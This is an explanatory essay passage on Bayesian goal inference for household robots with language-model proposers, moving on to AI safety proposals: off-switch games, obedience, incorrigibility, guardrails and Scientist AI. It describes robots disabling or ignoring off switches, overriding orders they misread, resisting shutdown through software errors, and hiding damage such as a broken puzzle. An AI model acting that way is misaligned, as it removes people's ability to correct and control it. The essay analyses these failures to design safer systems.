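Suppose the robot's list contains only A (take the used dishes away) and B (remove everything), with probabilities of 67% and 33% after the instruction. The person wants C (leave the puzzle). She removes a plate and a newspaper and wipes round the puzzle, as before. Then she removes a vase and leaves the puzzle alone a second time. Before each action, the robot can calculate that action's probability by averaging its likelihoods under A and B, weighted by the current probabilities of A and B.

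| Action | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Predicted probability | A's posterior afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a plate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Removes a newspaper | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Wipes round the puzzle | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 82% |
| Removes a vase | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 36% |
| Leaves the puzzle again | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 85% |

Hypothesis A finishes with a posterior probability of 85%, well above where it started, although four of the five actions were improbable when they happened. The posterior swings back and forth because each hypothesis explains only part of what she does. Her behaviour looks irrational under both, since someone who wanted only the dishes gone wouldn't take a newspaper and a vase, and someone who wanted everything gone wouldn't leave the puzzle twice.

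A low probability doesn't by itself show that a hypothesis is missing. If someone clears ten plates one by one in random order, any particular order has a probability of about 1 in 3.6 million, even if the robot's model of her is exactly right. A *predictive check* therefore compares what happened with what the hypotheses predicted. Suppose the robot has observed five actions, and for each of the last four, the action itself and everything less probable had a combined probability of at most 15%. If the list of hypotheses were adequate, four or more such surprises in five actions would occur at most about 0.2% of the time.

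The check must use evidence that the proposer hadn't read. A language model that has just read all five actions can easily write a sentence that fits them, so testing that sentence on the same actions proves very little.

### A robot that estimates how well it understands

Bobu and colleagues built a similar check into the inference itself. Designers usually fix β, the reliability of people's choices in inverse planning, in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot infers it together with the goal:

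b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Here θ is a goal, u is what the person does, and b and b′ are the robot's beliefs before and after seeing it. If some goal explains the person's behaviour well, the robot assigns more probability to that goal paired with a high β. If none does, it assigns more probability to low values of β for every goal. At β = 0 the person's actions do not change the robot's belief. When the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal, the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input.

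In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's goals were combinations of three features: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's features represented, the robot estimated a low β for every goal.

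The method failed when people gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position. Some of their demonstrations happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. This kind of check cannot detect a missing goal when a listed goal predicts the same behaviour.

A milder failure also occurred in the other direction. People who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula for that goal favoured pushing it down at once. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the right goal was on the list, but all 12 demonstrations together gave one.

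In a later experiment, another group of 12 people pushed the arm while it was moving, to correct the height or the angle of the cup. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no feature for what they were correcting, a robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β. When the robot did have the feature, the two performed about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but no significant difference in whether the robot did the task the way they wanted. This is to be expected, since estimating β only kept the robot from learning something false and didn't give it a way to represent what they were asking for.

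Bobu and colleagues describe two limitations that matter a great deal for hybrid systems. First, their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people act. Second, in a rich hypothesis space, some hypothesis will nearly always explain any single input, so detecting a gap takes more evidence, and more varied evidence. The set of English sentences is a very rich hypothesis space, so a hybrid that writes new candidates after every action may always have one that fits and never detect a problem.

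### Keeping some probability in reserve

A *catch-all hypothesis* is an explicit "none of these" option that reserves some probability for whatever is missing from the list. Bayes' rule requires it to have a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the robot gives it a prior of 0.1, leaving 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. Suppose also that its likelihood is 0.2 for every action. Someone choosing uniformly at random among five actions would take each with probability 0.2, so this likelihood corresponds to β = 0 in Bobu and colleagues' method.

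After the plate, the newspaper and the first wiping, the products for A and B are 0.0054 and 0.0012, as before. The product for the catch-all is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008, so its posterior is 0.11, barely above its prior of 0.1. After the vase and the second untouched puzzle, the products for A, B and the catch-all fall to 0.000054, 0.0000096 and 0.000032, and the catch-all's posterior rises to 0.33. A robot that stops to ask when the catch-all reaches 0.25 would now ask.

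The result depends heavily on the likelihood of 0.2, which we simply chose:

| Likelihood of every action under "none of these" | Posterior after three actions | Posterior after five actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 49% | 94% |

With a value of 0.1, the robot would never ask, and with 0.4, it would probably have asked after the third action. In principle, the right value is the average likelihood over all unlisted hypotheses, weighted by their priors, but nobody can calculate that. Some of these hypotheses predict her actions well (C would have reached 97% if it had been on the list with a prior of 0.1), but countless others predict them very badly.

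A high likelihood for the catch-all also causes false alarms. Suppose the person does want A, there are four plates, and the camera can tell them apart. The likelihood of taking one particular plate under A is then 0.9 / 4 = 0.225. After three plates, a catch-all with a constant likelihood of 0.4 has a posterior of 46%, even though she is doing what A predicts. At the very least, the catch-all's likelihood has to shrink as the robot describes actions in more detail. A language model could also supply this likelihood, as in the role-play version of GOOD, which simulates a user with no stated goal.

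Philosophers of science have debated this problem for decades. Kyle Stanford (2006) calls the missing hypotheses "unconceived alternatives". He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory by eliminating its known rivals, before anyone had thought of the theory that would later replace it. Abner Shimony (1970) proposed a catch-all hypothesis for such cases but, as Wenmackers and Romeijn report, advised against giving it a numerical prior. The catch-all contains no specific theory to compare with the others, so any number would be arbitrary.

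John Earman (1992) described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability and leaving the probabilities of older theories unchanged. He was not satisfied with this picture, partly because later theories would get less and less probability. In the table example, if C is the first newcomer and takes a tenth of the catch-all's prior, C's prior is only 0.01, but the five actions still raise it to 68%. If every newcomer instead takes half of what is left, and C comes tenth, after nine that don't fit the evidence, C's prior is about 0.0001 and the same actions raise it to only 3%. A language model can write nine useless hypotheses in seconds, so this would be a problem for a hybrid.

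Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid it by leaving both the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all unspecified. The posteriors of the listed hypotheses then contain an unknown, but one can still calculate the ratio of any two. In their proposal, the reasoner usually leaves out the catch-all and treats every probability as conditional on the list being complete. When the evidence looks too improbable, the reasoner brings the catch-all back, takes a new hypothesis out of it, assigns that hypothesis a prior retroactively and scores it on all the old evidence.

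This is a good description of what a hybrid system's posterior means. "A has a probability of 85%" is short for "if she wants either A or B, the probability that she wants A is 85%". But a robot has to decide whether to act or ask, and it can't compare an unspecified number with a threshold. For that decision, it seems better to use a rough catch-all hypothesis and adjust its likelihood in trials until it signals a missing hypothesis about as often as the list is actually incomplete. Its posterior then serves more as a warning that the list may be incomplete than as a probability.

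### Finding the missing hypothesis

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could switch to a richer hypothesis space when it finds a low β for every goal. A hybrid can easily do something similar by calling the proposer again.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system proposes new hypotheses after every observation, while a robot with a predictive check could wait until an observation is surprising. In Zendo, updating after each experiment was associated with a gain of about half a point. The prompt's contents also matter. In the later version of GOOD, Ma and colleagues have the proposer work from the existing goals and the latest round of dialogue. If the system misunderstood an earlier remark, the proposer may have only the mistaken goals to work from. A surprising observation would therefore be a good time for the fresh start suggested earlier.

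Restarting the search from scratch can change the result considerably. Zhang and colleagues took the older method, which settles on a single hypothesis, and ran it several times on the same data. In detecting a zero in a sequence of digits, accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across runs. On a simple linear formula, the worst of 15 runs had an error about 45 times that of the best. One run can evidently find a hypothesis that another misses, but all these runs used the same model, so they can't find a hypothesis that the model never proposes.

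A second language model might propose hypotheses that the first one misses. In the earlier coverage example, a proposer wrote C in 4% of samples in half of all households and never in the rest, so a hundred samples included it in 49% of households. If a second model has the same success rate, but the households where it never writes C are independent of the first model's, 50 samples from each include C in 68% of households. If both models miss C in the same households, coverage stays at 49%. The benefit depends on how much the models' misses overlap, which one could measure by comparing the hypotheses each one misses. Ellis's comparison of Codex with Llama 2 replaced one proposer with the other, so it doesn't show what a mixture would add.

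Zhang and colleagues varied their ten starting hypotheses by sampling each at a different temperature. A specific prompt, such as "What might she want left alone?", should raise the chance that the model proposes C much more than varying the temperature does. The designer has to anticipate the kind of omission, but not the particular puzzle. Repeating the same prompt hardly helped in Zendo, so changing the prompt is probably a better use of the same computation.

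People can supply hypotheses that no available model would write. On the ARC grid puzzles, descriptions written by people raised the score by 12 points. In a household, the obvious source is the person who gave the instruction. The robot can also save every intent she has confirmed and include it in each new list of hypotheses. This would take almost no extra work and would help most with her household's unusual habits.

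The most direct way to get a hypothesis from her is to ask. But for the reason given earlier, a robot that lists only A and B and chooses questions by expected information gain will never ask "Is it one of these, or something else?"

Adding a catch-all hypothesis changes the calculation of expected information gain. The table shows the results after the five actions, assuming that someone who wants neither A nor B is equally likely to answer yes or no to the question about dishes.

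| Question | Without a catch-all | With the catch-all at 33% |
|---|---|---|
| "Only the dishes?" | 0.61 bits | 0.50 bits |
| "One of these, or something else?" | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

With the catch-all, the question about something else becomes the better one. Asking "What would you like me to do with the things on the table?" would be better still, because her answer could contain C itself. Ma and colleagues' system has a related feature that tells the language model which goals have scored too low to act on, so that the model can talk about them. This may recover a goal that the scorer ranked too low, but not one that is missing from the list.

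### Scoring a hypothesis after seeing the evidence

The robot wrote C because of the five actions, which raises the question of whether those actions can also count in favour of C.

Philosophers know a version of this as the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference, and scientists took this as strong support for the theory. But if a Bayesian has already taken the evidence into account, updating on it again changes nothing, so the evidence seems unable to support a new theory.

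*The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that old evidence can support a new theory, because support depends on how probable each theory makes the evidence, regardless of whether the theory or the evidence came first. The paper cites a calculation that favours Einstein's theory over Newton's by about 30 to 1. It also warns that fitting a theory to old evidence can lead people to overestimate how probable the theory makes that evidence.

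A hybrid can avoid counting the evidence twice by keeping the prior separate from the proposal distribution. The proposer can use all the evidence, because importance weighting or merging duplicates prevents its proposal probabilities from affecting the weights of the listed candidates. The evidence then affects those weights only through the likelihood, provided that the prior is what it would have been if nobody had seen the evidence.

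If a proposer has already seen the evidence and the system treats its samples as samples from the prior, the system counts that evidence twice. Suppose the proposer has seen three actions (the plate, the newspaper and the first wiping) and generates A, B and C in proportion to their correct posteriors of 33%, 7% and 60%. If the system then weights each sample by the likelihood of the same three actions, C rises to 95%. The error favours the true hypothesis here, but it would exaggerate the evidence from a coincidence just as much.

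The other danger is that somebody may choose the prior after reading the evidence. Suppose the proposer writes hypothesis R, "She wants that plate, that newspaper and that vase gone and the puzzle left", which only restates what happened. Suppose also that R gives all five actions the highest possible likelihood, 1, while C gives them a combined likelihood of 0.02.

With 20 objects on the table, there are 1,140 possible sentences like R, each naming a different set of three. Suppose that, before seeing any actions, the robot divides a total prior of 10% equally among them, so that R gets 0.009%. If the other 90% is divided among A, B and C as before, the five actions put R at about 5% and C at 93%. But if the robot reads the evidence first and then gives R the full 10%, because it is the only sentence of this kind on the list, R ends up at 98%. This is a mistake because it gives the prior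 of all 1,140 sentences to the one that the evidence picked out.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes an ideal solution. Every hypothesis that a computer could express has a prior of 2^−K from the start, where K is the length of the shortest program for it. A newly proposed hypothesis keeps that prior, which is low for one like R. No computer can calculate K in general, so real systems need a substitute.

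Without such a fixed prior, a learner that keeps adding hypotheses may never converge on the truth. A standard Bayesian learner is practically certain to converge on the true hypothesis if its countable list includes it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism lose this guarantee, even after the true hypothesis has been added to the list. Convergence can fail when the learner keeps adding false hypotheses, each fitted to past data. One of them can take much of the posterior and predict the next observation badly, and by then the learner has added another.

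Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. They set its likelihood on past data equal to the probability the learner had given those data, and they also limit the priors of new hypotheses. In the table example, C would enter at its prior of 10%, whatever happened in the first five actions. If the person next removes a magazine and leaves the puzzle a third time, with the same likelihoods as for the newspaper and the wiping, C reaches 70%. The precaution makes the robot wait for two more observations, which matters little unless it has to act before they arrive.

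A hybrid can avoid even this delay if its prior comes from a language model that hasn't been shown the evidence. The prior probabilities of all possible sentences then add up to no more than one, which limits the total for new false hypotheses, however many are proposed. A prior that only divides by the number of words has no such limit, because the number of possible sentences grows much faster with length than the penalty does. R has 14 words and C has eight, so this prior would be lower for R by a factor of only 1.75. After the five actions, R would be almost 29 times as probable as C.

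## Acting on the inferred goal: obedience and proposals for safe AI

A wrong posterior does no damage until the robot acts on it. Before acting, the robot can compare the expected value of going ahead with that of asking, but a missing hypothesis can reverse the result.

Suppose the robot has watched the plate, the newspaper and the first wiping, and has two options. It can take only the dishes away, which is worth 1 if the person wants A (take the used dishes away) and 0.3 if she wants anything else, since the dishes had to go anyway. Or it can ask first, which is worth 0.7 whatever she wants, because the robot then does the right thing but has interrupted her. The expected value of taking the dishes is

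p(A) × 1 + (1 − p(A)) × 0.3

| | p(A) | Taking the dishes | Asking | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is missing from the list | 82% | 0.87 | 0.70 | Acts |
| C is on the list | 33% | 0.53 | 0.70 | Asks |

The robot asks whenever p(A) is below 57%. The person actually wants C (leave the puzzle), so the robot in the first row gets 0.3 where it expected 0.87. Asking would have been worth more than twice as much. A catch-all hypothesis with the likelihood of 0.2 used earlier would lower the value of acting to 0.81 after three actions and to just under 0.70 after five, so it would correct the decision only after two more actions.

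### Why a robot would let someone stop it

The same calculation can decide whether a robot accepts correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that is considering an action without knowing its value U to a person. The robot can act at once or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also announce the action and wait, and the person then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

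Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action of value U proceed, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U.

If the person always chooses correctly, she stops the action whenever U is negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing from waiting, and loses something if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

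The robot that watched 20 dinners with only A and B (remove everything) on its list ended up 99.96% sure of B, although the person wants C. Suppose that removing everything is worth 1 under B and −1 otherwise, and that the robot expects the person to make the wrong choice 1% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.990 and acting at once 0.999, so the robot clears the table without giving her a chance to object. With these numbers, waiting is the best option only if the robot's probability for B is between 1% and 99%. Because C was missing from its list, the robot became too sure of B to see any value in waiting for the person, who would have stopped it.

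The car ignores the toddler and the robot ignores the person because each is confident and expects the human to make mistakes, but only the car is right.

In the off-switch game, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more but also makes it less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from, so making every robot less certain isn't a good solution.

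The game also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can give a robot further reasons not to defer, even to a rational person. In a household, for example, the robot may have seen that the dishwasher is broken, while only the person knows that her daughter is coming back to finish the puzzle. Simple remedies, such as telling the person more, can make the robot defer less.

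### What missing features do to obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that estimates what a person cares about from all her orders so far. At each step, she orders an action, and the robot takes the action that is best according to its estimate, even if she ordered a different one. If its model of her is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, the ideal version of this robot does better than one that always obeys. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best for her.

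Milli and colleagues then gave the robot an incorrect model of the person's preferences. In their simulations, each step offered ten actions described by ten features, and the person's preferences were a set of weights, one per feature. A robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model. It still did better than a blindly obedient robot, and eventually gained the full advantage of acting on the preferences it inferred. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

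The likely explanation is that an order based on a feature the robot can't represent looks like a mistake to the robot. In an extreme case, no possible preference justifies the order. Suppose a robot describes three actions by two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action is never the single best, whatever weights the features have, so the robot won't follow an order to take it. A household robot that acts on its most probable hypothesis and knows only A and B has the same problem with the order "clear everything except the puzzle".

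These results still hold when a language model proposes the hypotheses, because they don't depend on where the hypotheses come from. The error now comes from a hypothesis that the proposer didn't write, rather than a feature that the designer left out. But a language model makes one kind of correction much easier. If the person says "leave the puzzle", the proposer reads those words and will almost certainly write C, whereas a robot with fixed features can't represent that information.

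A bare "Stop!" contains much less information. Suppose the robot is 99.96% sure of B and thinks that she would shout this 1% of the time under B and 99% of the time under A. Her shout lowers its confidence in B only to 96%, so carrying on still looks worthwhile. The robot needs the proposer to respond to the shout by writing C, which would easily become the most probable hypothesis once the system scored it on all 20 evenings.

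A proposer that can write a hypothesis to fit any order resembles a model with surplus features, which errs on the side of obedience. This is also a problem when the person misspeaks. If she says "put the glasses in the oven" when she means the dishwasher, the hypothesis that she wants them in the oven fits her words perfectly, and only a low prior can stop the robot from acting on it.

### Errors that better proposals can't fix

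In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the case for deference assumes too much about the rest of the software. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the robot has to learn which from the person. In 10% of cases, however, a programming error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the person could tell the robot about θ would change its choice. The robot loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, and no policy the person could follow makes up for it.

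A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot treats an order to shut down as more evidence about θ. Hard-coding the robot to obey the button helps, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey tries two changes to the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly. Making the robot roughly indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button would leave it slightly better off.

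A similar error could occur in the table example. If a programmer enters the value of asking as 0.07 instead of 0.7, the robot will never ask, even if C is on the list with the correct posterior, because taking the dishes is always worth at least 0.3.

Milli and colleagues suggested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if the model can't. Carey objects that the robot can pass this check for the wrong reason. If its software treats a good action and a bad action as the same one, the robot seems to predict the person's orders perfectly, passes the check and then performs the bad action every time.

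Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) presents the disagreement as a debate over whether these agents' not always obeying is a feature or a bug. The case for a separate stop command seems strong for a household robot, because if a child triggers it by mistake, the worst result is usually that the dishes are left dirty.

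### Letting people judge the hypotheses

Some proposals for making much more capable AI safe also separate writing hypotheses from weighing them. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) suggests that people should do the weighing. He worries that a neural network trained on one set of examples may generalise to new questions in ways that no sensible person would.

Barnes illustrates this in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. The rules "huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" and "huskies are the photographs with a lot of white at the bottom" fit the labelled examples equally well. A person would find the first rule far more plausible, but a network may well learn the second.

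In Christiano's scheme, the hypothesis is a text Z, such as a set of instructions for recognising breeds. The system looks for the text that maximises

log Prior(Z) + sum of log P(y | x, Z) over every labelled example (x, y)

The score is the logarithm of prior times likelihood, so the highest-scoring text has the highest posterior. People judge how plausible a text Z is, and how likely label y would be for photograph x if Z were true. People can't read billions of examples, so neural networks learn to imitate their judgments. People then label a sample of the new photographs while consulting the highest-scoring text, and another network learns to label the rest.

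Neither author settles who should propose the texts. Searching directly through long texts is difficult, so both suggest that people could write candidates or revisions and that a model could learn to imitate them. If this worked, the system would learn from far more data than anyone could read but generalise the way people do.

The main objection is that the search may fail. Christiano concedes that finding a good text could be much harder than training an ordinary network, which would give developers a reason to use the network instead. A poor search also has the same effect as a poor proposer. If the search never finds the rule about fluffy dogs, the rule about snow may be selected even though people consider it implausible.

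Another problem is that the best text might be enormous. Christiano originally answered that nobody would need to read all of it, because AI systems could debate a question in front of a person and cite only the relevant passages. In later comments, he was less optimistic about compressing so much knowledge, and thought a competitive Z might have to look a lot like the weights of a neural network. Barnes considers using a network with written notes on what its parts do, and having people judge whether the notes and the network's structure make sense together.

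Even a good text wouldn't prevent rare failures in the networks that imitate people. In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a model that learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, with a 1 in 10N chance that any given answer is catastrophic. The model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterward. Christiano agreed that his method limits only the average error and needs separate protection against rare errors.

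### Letting a pessimistic theory block an action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to decide which actions to block. An agent suggests an action, and a guardrail estimates how likely the action is to cause harm. The guardrail can base this estimate on the most pessimistic theory of the world that is still plausible, instead of averaging over all theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member is right, so an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks it is.

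To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. The true probability of harm is then never higher than the most pessimistic estimate in the set. The result doesn't require independent observations, but the true theory must have a prior above zero.

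In the table example, suppose we want 95% reliability (δ = 0.05) and give C a prior of 10%. Any α below 0.005 will do, so we choose 0.004. If C is on the list, it has almost all the posterior probability after 20 dinners, and the guardrail stops the robot from removing the puzzle. If C is missing, its prior is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition. The posterior is then 99.96% for B and 0.04% for A, so only B stays in the set. The guardrail lets the robot remove the puzzle because doing so harms nobody under B.

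Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game with ten possible actions, in which the agent collects rewards but the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. The agent considered 1,024 possible formulas for the rewards, which always included the true one. The guardrail seldom blocked anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent, and it blocked almost everything when α was close to 0. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the formulas.

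For 95% reliability with 1,024 equally probable formulas, α must be below about 0.00005. The proven guarantee therefore applies when the guardrail is extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which behaviour is harmless.

They also propose training neural networks to sample theories roughly in proportion to their posterior. Such a network would seldom produce improbable theories, but the guardrail may depend on one of them. If the most pessimistic plausible theory has a posterior of 1%, a hundred samples will miss it 37% of the time. A separate search for cautious theories, which Bengio and colleagues also consider necessary, would help. For the robot, that search could be a prompt such as "How might this upset her?"

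They hope that partial theories could weaken the requirement that the true theory be on the list. People worry about specific things that could go wrong without having a complete theory of the world, and a guardrail might work the same way. The partial theory that she may want to finish the puzzle would be enough to stop the robot from removing it, even if the robot knew nothing else about her wishes. But a person or a system still has to think of that possibility.

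A guardrail that keeps several theories also helps when the evidence fits them equally well. "She wants the puzzle kept intact" and "She wants never to find out that it is broken" predict the same reactions if she always finds out. Keeping only the second theory could allow the robot to break the puzzle and hide the pieces. If both stay in the plausible set, the guardrail blocks any action that is harmful under either one.

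### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio now leads a research programme based on related ideas. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own to pursue. It would generate hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. The same AI would propose and weigh the hypotheses, so the two steps could share blind spots.

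LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit behind the programme, published a formal safety case in July 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) explains that the case relies on two design choices. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The robot would treat it as a fact that the person said "Clear the table", but would treat what she wants as a hypothesis. Second, training rewards the system for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for the effects of its answers. LawZero argues that the system therefore has no incentive to manipulate anyone, and that under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

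One objection is that a predictor this capable might develop something like goals anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) claimed that a Scientist AI would have no situational awareness. A comment on a forum post about the paper replies that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its model of the world could work like persistent goals. The 2026 safety case argues that serious harm would require many coordinated dishonest answers, which the training doesn't encourage and would penalise for inaccuracy. LawZero calls this a formal case that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

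The safety case also explicitly excludes one-off honest mistakes, which a missing hypothesis can cause. A predictor that has never considered C can report that A is 82% probable without deception or a hidden goal, and a robot that relies on it won't ask. An honest predictor may still need the pessimistic guardrail, but the guardrail needs the missing hypothesis too. Bengio warns of confidently wrong predictions about harm in his blog post on the guardrail idea, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*.

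The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with Bengio, says the biggest practical objection used to be that customers want agents, which a pure predictor isn't. Bengio now believes an honest predictor can be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, but the published safety case doesn't cover such agents. Critics also say the approach could arrive too late, given how fast and expensive frontier AI development has become. Bengio replies that the new design need not cost more and could be built in stages. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. The case for the design remains mostly theoretical until LawZero reports results from that work.

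### What a person can check in a list of sentences

All these proposals would be easier to trust if people could read the hypotheses, at least on a small scale. If the robot displays "A: 82%, B: 18%" before it acts, the person who gave the instruction can see that neither hypothesis mentions leaving the puzzle. A designer can also check the numbers behind the result and find, for example, that a hypothesis ranks first only because the prior favours short sentences. It would be much harder to find a comparable error in a neural network that directly outputs an action.

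A missing sentence is harder to notice, as the fault-tree study showed, so the list is a better safeguard when the speaker reads it herself.

A correct sentence can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose C tops the list and the person approves it. The robot still has to match "the unfinished puzzle" to objects on the table, and it might count the assembled part as the puzzle but not the loose pieces beside it. She would have no reason to object until the robot swept them into the bin. Showing her the planned actions as well, perhaps by highlighting everything the robot is about to remove, would reveal this mistake.

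Barnes describes a similar problem with annotated networks. A note might say that part of a network detects huskies when it actually detects snow, and nobody would notice the difference on the labelled photographs. The hope is that people would find the network's structure implausible, for instance because the supposed husky detector responds without input from ears or fur. To notice this, they would need to understand the network as well as the note.

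The numbers beside the sentences can be just as opaque. A reader can see that the likelihood of the instruction under C is 0.1, but if a language model supplied that number, the reader can't see how the model arrived at it. The model can be asked for an explanation, but that explanation may not describe the process that produced the number.

Finally, people can only check what they have time to read. A robot that drew 100 candidate hypotheses after each of five actions would produce 500 sentences in one evening, before removing duplicates. It could show its user only the three most probable hypotheses, but this would hide the improbable ones, including any that a cautious guardrail would use to block an action. It would be better to also show the most probable hypothesis under which the planned action does serious harm, even if its posterior is only 1%.
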